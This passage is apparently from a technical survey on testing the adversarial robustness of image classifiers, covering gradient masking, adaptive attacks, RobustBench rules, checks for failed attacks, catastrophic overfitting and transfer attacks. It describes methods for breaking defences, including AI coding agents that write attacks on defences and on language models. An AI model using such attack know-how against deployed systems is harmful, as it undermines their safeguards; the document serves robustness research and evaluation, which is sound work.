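| Defence | What hides the gradient | Repair | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after repair |
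|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | on/off values | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding images from patches of clean ones, and similar methods | operations without derivatives, and randomness | BPDA and EOT | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | randomness | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | a search loop | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

Diffusion-based purification, a more recent defence, adds random noise to an image, then removes it over many steps with a generative model. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues, which found that earlier tests had computed the gradients through this process incorrectly and used too few random draws. With both mistakes corrected, the defence's robustness collapsed, even when the model took a majority vote over several runs. Talluri recommends at least 50 draws for such tests.

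### Attacks built for one defence

BPDA and EOT are general tools, but the evaluator still has to decide where to apply them and what the attack should optimise. By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack from its designers, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen defences using known techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence but had not adapted it to the new one.

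One of the thirteen, The Odds are Odd, rejects an input if random noise changes the model's logits in an unusual way. It easily detects standard attacks because PGD produces images that the model classifies with abnormally high confidence, and the Carlini-Wagner attack produces images abnormally close to the decision boundary. The designers had combined PGD with EOT, but averaging over the noise does not stop PGD from pushing the confidence too high.

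Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective instead. They picked an ordinary image xₜ from another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

where z(x) is the list of logits for image x. The altered image then has nearly the same logits as an ordinary image, so little about it looks suspicious. Every altered image fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them. When they also averaged this objective over the noise, it caught none. The designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

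The k-winners-take-all network keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch on a different set of units. The network has gradients, but each is valid only in a very small region, so Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. This lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%, but it required two million gradients per image, about a thousand times as many as AutoAttack uses.

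Few defences survive this kind of testing. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims Mądry and colleagues made for their adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers ordinary accuracy and does not carry over to other threat models. Defences with proofs based on random smoothing also hold up, but usually only against changes too small for people to notice.

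### Which models RobustBench accepts

Designing a new attack for every entry would be too much work for a leaderboard, so RobustBench limits which models can enter. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) sets three conditions:

- The model's outputs must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the input. Otherwise a tester needs gradient-free attacks, which are usually weaker, or a substitute chosen by hand.
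- The model must always give the same output for the same input. EOT is sometimes not enough for random models, and robust accuracy has a different meaning for them.
- The model must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image. Testing such a model usually takes a combination of hand-made losses.

These conditions describe where AutoAttack's results are likely to be reliable, and the tool now warns users when a model violates one. A defence that violates them isn't necessarily weak; some proofs of robustness depend on randomness. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear. Until then, a tester who runs AutoAttack on a randomised model should not rank the result alongside the leaderboard's figures.

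Meeting the conditions does not guarantee a correct score. The model with logits multiplied by 100 meets all three because its logits have usable gradients, and AutoAttack happens to include losses that can use them. The k-winners-take-all network also got onto the leaderboard. Its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy for the leaderboard version, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then lowered it to 7.4% by running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one.

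In the original AutoAttack run, Square Attack lowered the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points after the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues turned this into an automatic check, so AutoAttack now warns the user whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than a further 0.2 points. When they published the paper, the check had flagged only this network among more than 120 evaluations.

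### Signs that an attack has failed

A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is among five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. The others are:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not succeed on every image.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

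Habibi and colleagues' oscillator network shows the black-box sign, because images made for another network did more damage than PGD.

A single check can miss gradient masking. When a model's logits are multiplied by 100, FGSM and PGD both find no adversarial examples, so comparing them reveals no problem. PGD also fails with an unlimited perturbation budget, however, which reveals the masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that even all five checks together miss some cases of masking, although researchers had begun to treat them as a conclusive test. The paper covers defences that inject random noise into the network.

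*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) replaces these rules of thumb with six checks that a program can run:

| Problem | How the program detects it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable outputs | The loss varies by at least 10% on average over 100 random points very close to the image | EOT |
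| Discarded success | The last image does not fool the model, but an earlier one did | Return the best image found |
| Attack stopped too soon | The last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Attack on a simplified model | The image fools the simplified model but not the real one | Include the missing parts in the attack |
| Stuck search | An attack with an unlimited budget fails | Use a different loss |

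The program checks for missing gradients and unstable outputs on a few images before the attack starts, to avoid wasting a full run. The check for missing gradients would catch the model with logits multiplied by 100, but the check for stopping too soon would miss it because the model's loss never changes and the attack appears to have finished.

A toolkit's own code can discard a successful attack. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model. A wrapper that saves the best image, like AttackBench's, fixes this. Finding a better loss or a good substitute for a missing component is much harder to automate. Even if none of the six checks finds a problem, a stronger attack may still succeed.

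### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack more directly. They change the model so that it certainly has an adversarial example, then see whether the attack finds it:

1. Take a test image and pick random points around it, some well inside the perturbation budget and some at its edge.
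2. Run all of them through the network without its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original model's.
5. Run the original attack. Every edge point is an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.
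6. Try about as many random points as the attack used queries, to see how hard the task was.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Without the rescaling in step 4, a model that multiplies its logits by 100 might get a new last layer that produces logits of ordinary size. The cross-entropy attack would then pass, although it fails on the original model.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, all of which stronger attacks have since broken. In eleven cases, the original attack failed the test. One of these defences had a reported accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack behind that figure found only 4% of the planted examples. The researchers found in the code that batch normalisation was still updating its averages during the attack, as it does when someone leaves a model in training mode. They fixed this and increased PGD from 20 steps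 to 75. The attack then found every planted example, and the defence's accuracy fell to 1% or less.

Two weak evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the attack pushed images away from the model's predicted class, as ART's untargeted attacks do by default, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The planted test cannot detect this problem because the altered model classifies every starting image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy, and random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

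A tester can make the test harder by placing the new decision boundary closer to the edge points, which leaves fewer adversarial examples to find. Zimmermann and colleagues tried this on a defence whose accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the test got harder, both versions of PGD found fewer planted examples, while FAB kept finding all of them. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If random search then does nearly as well, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is strong.

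An attack can also fail the test and still break the real defence, as four of the improved attacks did. The failed test then suggests that an even stronger attack may exist. It is therefore a good reason to distrust a high robustness score, but it doesn't invalidate the adversarial examples the attack has already found.

Defences with a detector need two versions of the test. In one version, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts, and in the other, a planted example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but is unlikely to pass both. The test also assumes that the last layer is linear, so designers of other classifiers have to adapt it.

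### What Auto-ART automates

Talluri's open-source framework, Auto-ART, looks for gradient masking before it runs any expensive attacks. It flags a model if at least two of these three signals exceed a threshold:

- The average size of the loss gradient is above 0.1.
- The white-box and black-box results differ by more than 0.15.
- The gradient's sensitivity to small random noise is above 0.1.

Talluri reports that the screening detected masking in 92% of 12 set-ups known to have it (which would be 11). This rate is probably optimistic, because Talluri chose the gradient-size threshold to achieve it on the same 12 set-ups.

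The published formula for gradient size treats a large gradient as the warning sign, so a model whose gradient has vanished gets a perfect score of zero. If the logits are multiplied by 100, the gradient would also stay at zero under small noise. Only the check for a gap between white-box and black-box results could then trigger, and that alone would not make Auto-ART flag the model. Pintor and colleagues' check for a zero gradient would detect the problem.

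Auto-ART's other screening measure, the Robustness Diagnostic Index, compares the distances between classes with the distances within them, using features from the network's last hidden layer. It takes about 12 seconds per model, compared with 360 for AutoAttack, and ranked ten CIFAR-10 models in an order similar to AutoAttack's (a Kendall correlation of 0.82, where 1 means the same order). The index is therefore useful for deciding which models to test first. But by itself it detected only 42% of the masking set-ups, and Talluri has not validated it beyond CIFAR-10.

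After the screening, Auto-ART runs attacks in several norms and reports both the average and the worst result. If the screening flagged the model, Auto-ART changes which attacks it prioritises. This automates the choice among existing attacks, but breaking a defence like The Odds are Odd required a new attack objective.

### Adaptive attacks by AI agents

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated, because each defence needs its own. This is a good argument against any fixed suite of attacks, but it doesn't apply to an AI agent that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it.

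*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for agents that attack defences. An agent gets a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to produce adversarial versions of the images. The attack counts as successful if it lowers the model's accuracy to less than half its ordinary value. The benchmark contains 75 defences, of which 51 are implementations from real research code and 24 are from a self-study course that rewrote known defences to make them easy to analyse.

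The researchers split the work into four stages. The best agent on the real code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the model on an image | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through the whole model | 22 |
| Make FGSM work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

The agent could not get the old code to run for 20 defences. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, mostly because they kept calling functions that do not exist in that version. Gradient masking caused many of the later failures. In one case the agent replaced a non-differentiable operation with a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which is useless for an attack. When PGD had a gradient but following it did not produce a successful attack, the agent never found the right fix.

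The same agent broke 13 of the 24 course defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of them, but only about 13% of the real ones. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), an ensemble of stronger agents broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the real ones.

The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, so current ones can probably break many more defences. A perfect score may be impossible, however, because the collection includes some adversarially trained models that nobody is known to have broken. Even in the first version, the cost was only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so a designer could have an agent attack a new defence before publishing it, although a failed attack would be only weak evidence that the defence is robust.

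More recent work uses agents to improve the attacks. *ARMOR* (2026) proposes agents that coordinate several image attacks and adapt them to each image, whereas AutoAttack runs a fixed sequence. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents designed new white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did much worse without access to the code of those methods.

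## How architecture and training settings change robustness

A model's score under attack can rise because fewer adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget, or because the attack finds fewer of those that exist. A new layer or learning rate can cause either, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

A second attack of a different kind can often find adversarial examples that the first one missed. Of the two TRADES-trained CIFAR-100 networks compared earlier, the second had higher accuracy under PGD-10. Li and colleagues also tested both networks with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The first network kept 24.3% accuracy, almost the same as under PGD. The second network's accuracy fell from 28.7% under PGD to 12.2% under Square Attack, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for many of its images.

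Longer attacks and adversarial examples made on other models provide similar evidence, as do verifiers for small networks. If all of these methods rank two models the same way, the models probably differ in true robustness, though attacks alone cannot prove it.

### Architecture: 6,466 networks

NAS-Bench-201 is a collection of small image classifiers, each built by repeating one block. The block has six connections, and each is a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a direct copy or nothing. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs, of which 6,466 are distinct.

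Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked all of them after ordinary training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet. They ran FGSM at 11 budgets. They also ran 40 steps of PGD, 100 steps of Auto-PGD and 5,000 queries of Square Attack, each at budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255. These are CIFAR-10 accuracies at ε = 1/255, with averages over 100 searches in the lower two rows:

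| | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Auto-PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network for each column | 94.7% | 69.2% | 58.9% | 54.0% | 73.6% |
| Local search for ordinary accuracy | 94.7% | 64.0% | 41.2% | 18.7% | 69.6% |
| Local search for FGSM accuracy | 93.9% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 23.2% | 69.5% |

Searching for networks with high FGSM accuracy finds ones that are nearly the best under FGSM but 31 points below the best under Auto-PGD. The 54.0% may be too high, since the top row uses the best network for each attack separately. Checking this would require that network's score under Square Attack.

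Among 408 networks with the same number of weights, accuracy averaged over all the attacks ranged from about 21% to 40%, so size does not explain the spread. Some of this range may come from random seeds, because Jung and colleagues tested one set of weights per design and dataset. But architecture probably accounts for much of it, because most of the top 20 networks place their convolutions one after another, and differences in seeds would not explain that pattern.

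Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under Adversarial Training*, trained the same 6,466 designs on adversarial examples, with three seeds and three datasets, which took about 107,000 GPU-hours. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM still ranged from about 40% to 70%. They then compared their CIFAR-10 ranking with the one from ordinary training:

| Score after ordinary training | Rank correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
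|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy, ε = 8/255 | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy, ε = 8/255 | 0.382 |

Surprisingly, the earlier PGD score is the worst predictor of the later PGD score. A likely reason is that PGD at 8/255 fools ordinarily trained networks on almost every image, so the differences between their scores are mostly noise. The two studies also used different PGD settings.

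The high correlations include many poor designs that are easy to rank, and the order is less consistent among the best designs. This makes little difference in practice. When Wu and colleagues ran a local search over their adversarially trained networks using ordinary accuracy alone, it found designs with 47.8% PGD accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the most robust design overall. Both benchmarks cover one family of small convolutional networks, so the rankings may not hold for other families.

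### The curvature of activation functions

An activation function is the nonlinear function that a network applies to the output of each unit. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply this function bends. One of their three families is

σ(x) = x / (1 + e^(−αx))

Its second derivative is largest at x = 0, where it equals α/2. As α increases, the bend gets sharper and the curve approaches ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and x for positive ones.

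Yu and colleagues trained networks adversarially with α from 1 to 50 and tested them with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy peaked when the maximum second derivative (the curvature) was between 4 and 10, which corresponds to α between 8 and 20 in this family. The other two families need different values of α to reach the same curvature, but below a curvature of 15, all three give nearly the same results at equal curvature. The peak also stayed between 4 and 10 for a wider network, two other training methods and CIFAR-100.

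They suggest that too little curvature limits what the network can represent, while too much makes the loss change abruptly with the weights. Other researchers have linked such abrupt changes to poor robustness on new images. They trained only one network per setting, so small differences between neighbouring values could be due to the random seed. The overall curve is more convincing, because random seeds are unlikely to produce the same peak so many times. Gradient masking is also a less likely explanation for the peak, because AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients.

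### Learning rate and two kinds of black-box attack

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) varied four training settings one at a time: learning rate, weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training), momentum (which carries over part of the previous update) and batch size. They used ordinary training, mostly of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, and attacked 1,000 images at ε = 8/255. They used a transfer attack, with adversarial examples made on ten other models with default training settings, and a query attack, Square Attack with 500 queries.

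The table covers a single network and a group of three, each trained on a different third of the data, whose logits are averaged:

| Learning rate | Single: no attack | Single: transfer | Single: queries | Group: no attack | Group: transfer | Group: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% | 75% | 62% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% | 90% | 30% | 36% |
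| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 2% | 46% |

Zimmer and Karame report that lowering the learning rate improves robustness to transferred attacks by up to 64 percentage points (from 2% to 66%), and that raising it improves robustness to query attacks by up to 28 points (from 20% to 48%). Both figures come from extreme settings. The second increase ends at the default rate of 0.1, so a developer who already uses that rate gains nothing by going higher.

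They explain both effects by smoothness, meaning how slowly the gradient changes as the input changes. A low learning rate tends to produce a less smooth model. The median cosine similarity between its gradients and those of the attacker's models falls from about 0.25 to about zero, so the attacker's changes push in the wrong directions.

For query attacks, they use an earlier result that the smallest successful change has an L2 size of at least

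c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³

Here c is the rise in loss needed for an error, g is the gradient and σ is the largest curvature of the loss. With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 10, a curvature of 10 guarantees that no adversarial example is closer than 0.08, while a curvature of 40 guarantees only 0.02. The lower guarantee fits the results, but it does not prove that a closer adversarial example exists.

Most of the gain against transferred attacks comes from those attacks working less well. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the single network keeps 48% accuracy under transfer but only 13% under a 500-query attack, so its robust accuracy is at most about 13%. A white-box attack, which the study did not include, would probably lower accuracy further. The 48% figure is still useful to a defender whose attackers can only transfer examples, although an attacker who also trained models at a low learning rate might do better.

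The gain in robustness can also come with a large loss of ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 20% but cut ordinary accuracy from 69% to 47%. Tuning all four settings together gave a single CIFAR-10 network 51% accuracy under transfer attacks and 30% under query attacks. Adversarial training scored 18 and 38 points higher, respectively, but required much more computation.

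### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of Σᵢ max over allowed δ of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause on image i. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack to approximate it:

1. Take a batch of training images and attack them, using the current weights.
2. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images.
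3. Move to the next batch and attack again, because the weights have changed.

With seven steps of PGD, this takes roughly seven times as many gradient computations as ordinary training. FGSM needs only one step. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that FGSM can work nearly as well if it starts from a random point within the budget. They trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

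| Attack used in training | No attack | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

Increasing the step from 10/255 to 16/255 eliminates the measured robustness while ordinary accuracy goes up.

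### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the attack used in training but not a stronger one. The earlier one-pixel classifier failed in a similar way, since FGSM's single step went past the inputs it misclassified and PGD's smaller steps found them.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy against FGSM attacks jumped at around epoch 13 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while accuracy against PGD-10 attacks dropped suddenly. A tester using only FGSM would conclude that robustness had improved when it had almost vanished.

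A random start does not reliably prevent this collapse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the same failure in FGSM training with random starts and in "free" adversarial training. Stopping early avoids the collapse but produces a less robust model than training otherwise could.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded a collapse in PGD-10 accuracy from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, with most of the fall taking only 75 batches. Afterward, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack was still 86%. The attack's three steps of 2/255 add up to less than the budget of 8/255, so even an iterative attack can miss the collapse if it is too short.

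Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust during the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69–77% of the robustness, so reducing that loss would barely push the weights back. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, in which a hidden pattern in the input triggers a particular answer, with the training attack's perturbation acting as a weak trigger. This is compatible with Pan's explanation, because the backdoor account describes what the network learns and Pan's describes why training does not undo it.

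Pan's remedy for training collapse resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images drops too far. With this remedy, a fast training method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs no longer collapsed in any, and it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. The remedy fails for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

### Why some TRADES scores are too high

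TRADES uses a multi-step attack in training, but its results can still mislead a short PGD test. It minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x), f(x′))

The KL term measures how much the model's probabilities differ between the original image x and the attacked image x′, and β sets the term's weight. The model can reduce this term either by becoming robust or by making its gradients so irregular that the training attack no longer finds images that change its answer.

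Li and colleagues saw signs of the second outcome. In some epochs, training accuracy was higher on attacked images than on the originals, so the attack was helping the network classify them. Batch size affected how often runs became unstable, as described earlier, and so did β and the learning rate. These are the numbers of unstable runs out of ten on CIFAR-100, with a batch size of 128:

| | Learning rate 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
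|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| β = 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| β = 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When TRADES was trained on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 256, only one of six runs was unstable at β = 1, and none were at β = 3 or 6. Settings that work on CIFAR-10 could therefore still produce masked gradients on CIFAR-100. Lowering the learning rate during training did not prevent this at β = 1. All three CIFAR-100 runs with such a schedule were unstable, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

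Developers usually save the weights after every epoch and keep the version with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. This makes the gradient masking problem worse, because masking raises PGD-10 accuracy, so the procedure favours masked versions.

Li and colleagues detect the problem with a measure of whether the attack has finished:

FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩

Here g is the gradient of the loss at the attacked image, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute entries. Suppose the loss on model C is minus its score, so that g = (−2, −1), and ε = 0.2. A completed attack has moved both pixels by −0.2, so its FOSC is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. An attack stuck at the original image has a FOSC of 0.6. A high value means the gradient still points to an allowed change the attack has not made. However, a gradient of zero also gives a FOSC of zero, so FOSC would fail to flag the model whose logits are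 multiplied by 100.

When FOSC exceeded a threshold, Li and colleagues added random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% for the unstable runs to 20.0%, about the same as for normal runs.

### How much random seeds matter

The attack's random seed usually matters little. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four models and got nearly identical scores. The training seed can matter much more. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two independently trained models varies with a standard deviation of s√2, even if both come from the same method:

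| Models and test | Standard deviation across seeds | For the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Normal TRADES runs, AutoAttack | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Unstable TRADES runs, AutoAttack | 3.4 points | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost detectors, verifier, ε = 0.0009 | 11.8 points | 16.7 points |
| MNIST networks, verifier, ε = 0.007 | 28.9 points | 40.9 points |

A two-point lead is therefore fairly good evidence when comparing stable TRADES models, but almost no evidence when comparing the MNIST networks. Training n models per method divides the values in the last column by √n.

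The verifier results come from Le and Cao, who also surveyed 11 papers on provable robustness. The papers' largest reported improvements were between 2.0 and 9.9 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that the improvements are probably unconvincing, but they measured seed variation on ordinarily trained networks, and methods designed for provable robustness may vary less. Settling this requires repeated runs of the papers' own methods.

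Picking the best seed is unreliable. Le and Cao split their 100 test images in half and compared each network's results on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.97 for MNIST but as low as 0.31 for the Mars images, so a seed that did well on one half of the Mars images could be only average on the other.

Two models with equal scores can still fail on different inputs. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) compared networks with the same architecture, training process and accuracy but different initial weights. The same attack found adversarial examples in different positions around the same image for each network.

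### Fine-tuning, pruning and quantising a tested model

Developers often change a model after testing it. Fine-tuning continues training on new data, pruning removes weights, and quantising stores numbers with fewer bits.

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked a pretrained image model during fine-tuning with seven methods. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, several methods reached about 90% ordinary accuracy within 1,000 updates. Accuracy under PGD at ε = 1/255 peaked at about 25% near update 400, then fell to about 10%. Testing near update 400 would therefore have given a much higher robustness score than testing the finished model.

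Fine-tuning does not always reduce robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compared ten language models before and after fine-tuning, using six attacks on four datasets. The eight with the BERT architecture became less robust, while the two with the Electra architecture became more robust. Two Electra models are too few to show that the architecture caused the difference.

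*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 26 methods for pruning networks while keeping them robust. Most of the methods that prune an already trained network then fine-tune it with adversarial training. The original papers used different attacks and set-ups, so their scores were hard to compare until Piras and colleagues retested the methods under the same conditions.

Compressing a model may barely change its accuracy under direct attack. *AERIAL* (2026) tested EEGNet, a network that classifies recordings of brain activity. Moderate pruning and quantisation each kept ordinary accuracy within one percentage point of the original, and accuracy under direct PGD attack stayed between 22% and 24%. Differences appeared when adversarial examples made on one version were used to attack another. Heavier pruning reduced ordinary accuracy to 26%, so the heavily pruned model's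 accuracy under attack is weak evidence about robustness.

Since the rounding in quantisation can hide gradients, *AERIAL* attacked a simulated version that still had usable gradients and checked the deployed version separately.

### Which changes call for a new test

A robustness score depends on the model's answers to every allowed change of every test image. A new test is therefore necessary whenever a modification could alter any of those answers:

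| Change | What happens to the model | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New architecture, training setting or seed | New weights | Full test, with several seeds if the claim is about a method |
| Fine-tuning or pruning | Altered weights | Full test of the finished model |
| Quantisation | Rounded numbers | Full test, with approximate gradients if rounding hides them |
| New software or hardware, same weights | Usually tiny numerical differences | Ordinary accuracy and saved adversarial examples, then a full test if either result changes |
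| Logits multiplied by a positive constant | Same answers, apart from rounding | No new test |

Software updates can change results slightly. Croce and colleagues found that different versions of PyTorch and its image library changed one model's ordinary accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points on 5,000 images, or about eight images.

A short PGD attack is more useful than ordinary accuracy for deciding whether a retrained model needs a full test. If the model's accuracy under the short attack is low, testers can reject it without running the full set of attacks. Ordinary accuracy cannot show whether a full test is needed because it rises during catastrophic overfitting.

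## Reusing test inputs on a different model

A tester can rerun an old attack on a new model, searching again with the new model's gradients or outputs. The tester can also replay altered images that an attack made for an earlier model and check which ones the new model gets wrong. The earlier model is called the source, and the new model is the target. An adversarial example transfers if the target also misclassifies it.

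Replay needs only one run of the model per saved image, while AutoAttack may need thousands. It also needs no gradients, so it works on decision trees and can find failures that gradient attacks miss, as it did for Habibi and colleagues' oscillator network. Software developers do something similar in regression testing, where they keep inputs that once broke a program and run them again after every change. Researchers also pass counterexamples between verification tools.

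Replaying saved test inputs on a different model does not search for that model's own weaknesses. The attack selected each saved change because it hurt the source model's performance, and the target model may be vulnerable to different changes.

### Two equally fragile models

Model C, the two-pixel classifier from earlier, has the score 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, and model F has the score 2x₁ − x₂. Both give the image (0.5, 0.5) a margin of 0.5. The L∞ budget is 0.2.

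| Image | How the attacker made it | Model C's score | Model F's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | original | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | attack on C | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | attack on F | 0.3 | −0.1 |

An attack on either model lowers that model's margin by 0.6 and succeeds. The same attack lowers the other model's margin by only 0.2, because darkening the first pixel lowers it by 0.4 but the change to the second pixel raises it by 0.2. A tester who saved (0.3, 0.3) and replayed it on F would record a pass, although F is as fragile as C. A tester who started with F and replayed its saved input on C would wrongly record a pass for C.

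The attack on C needs a budget of 0.5 to bring F to its decision boundary, three times the 0.167 that an attack on F needs. Attacking both models at once works better. Averaging the two scores cancels the second pixel's weights, so the joint attack darkens only the first pixel. At ε = 0.3 this gives (0.2, 0.5), which both models misclassify. At the same budget, the attack on C alone gives (0.2, 0.2), which F still classifies correctly.

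### Why adversarial examples transfer at all

For a linear target and an L2 budget, the effect of a transferred attack has a simple formula. A step of length ε along the source's gradient lowers the target's margin by

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. For C and F, cos θ is 0.6, so the transferred attack needs a step of 0.37 and the direct attack needs 0.22. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) measured the same cosine for classifiers that told handwritten 8s from 9s. The higher it was, the more closely the changes made for the source matched the changes an attacker would have made for the target. The size of the target's gradient matters too, so alignment alone does not predict the success rate. Low learning rates reduced transfer in Zimmer and Karame's experiments partly by bringing this cosine close to zero.

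*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes the similar gradients of separately trained networks to the data. Images contain patterns that help predict the class but that a small change can reverse, and different networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same ones. An attack that reverses such a pattern for one network also reverses it for other networks that learned it.

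The source model also has to be fairly smooth, because if its gradient changes sharply from point to point, the attack relies on details that no other model shares. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) fine-tuned source models to agree more closely with a separately trained network. Their gradients shrank, especially around attacked images, and their adversarial examples transferred better. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) argues that adversarial training makes a source model smoother but also makes its gradients less like those of an ordinary model, so a small amount of adversarial training produces the best source models.

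### Measured transfer rates

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and an L∞ budget of 16/255, twice the one most robustness tests use. These are success rates for five attacks on a ResNet-50, averaged over the targets in the last two columns:

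| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Three other convolutional networks | Four vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| I-FGSM (PGD without a random start) | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% |

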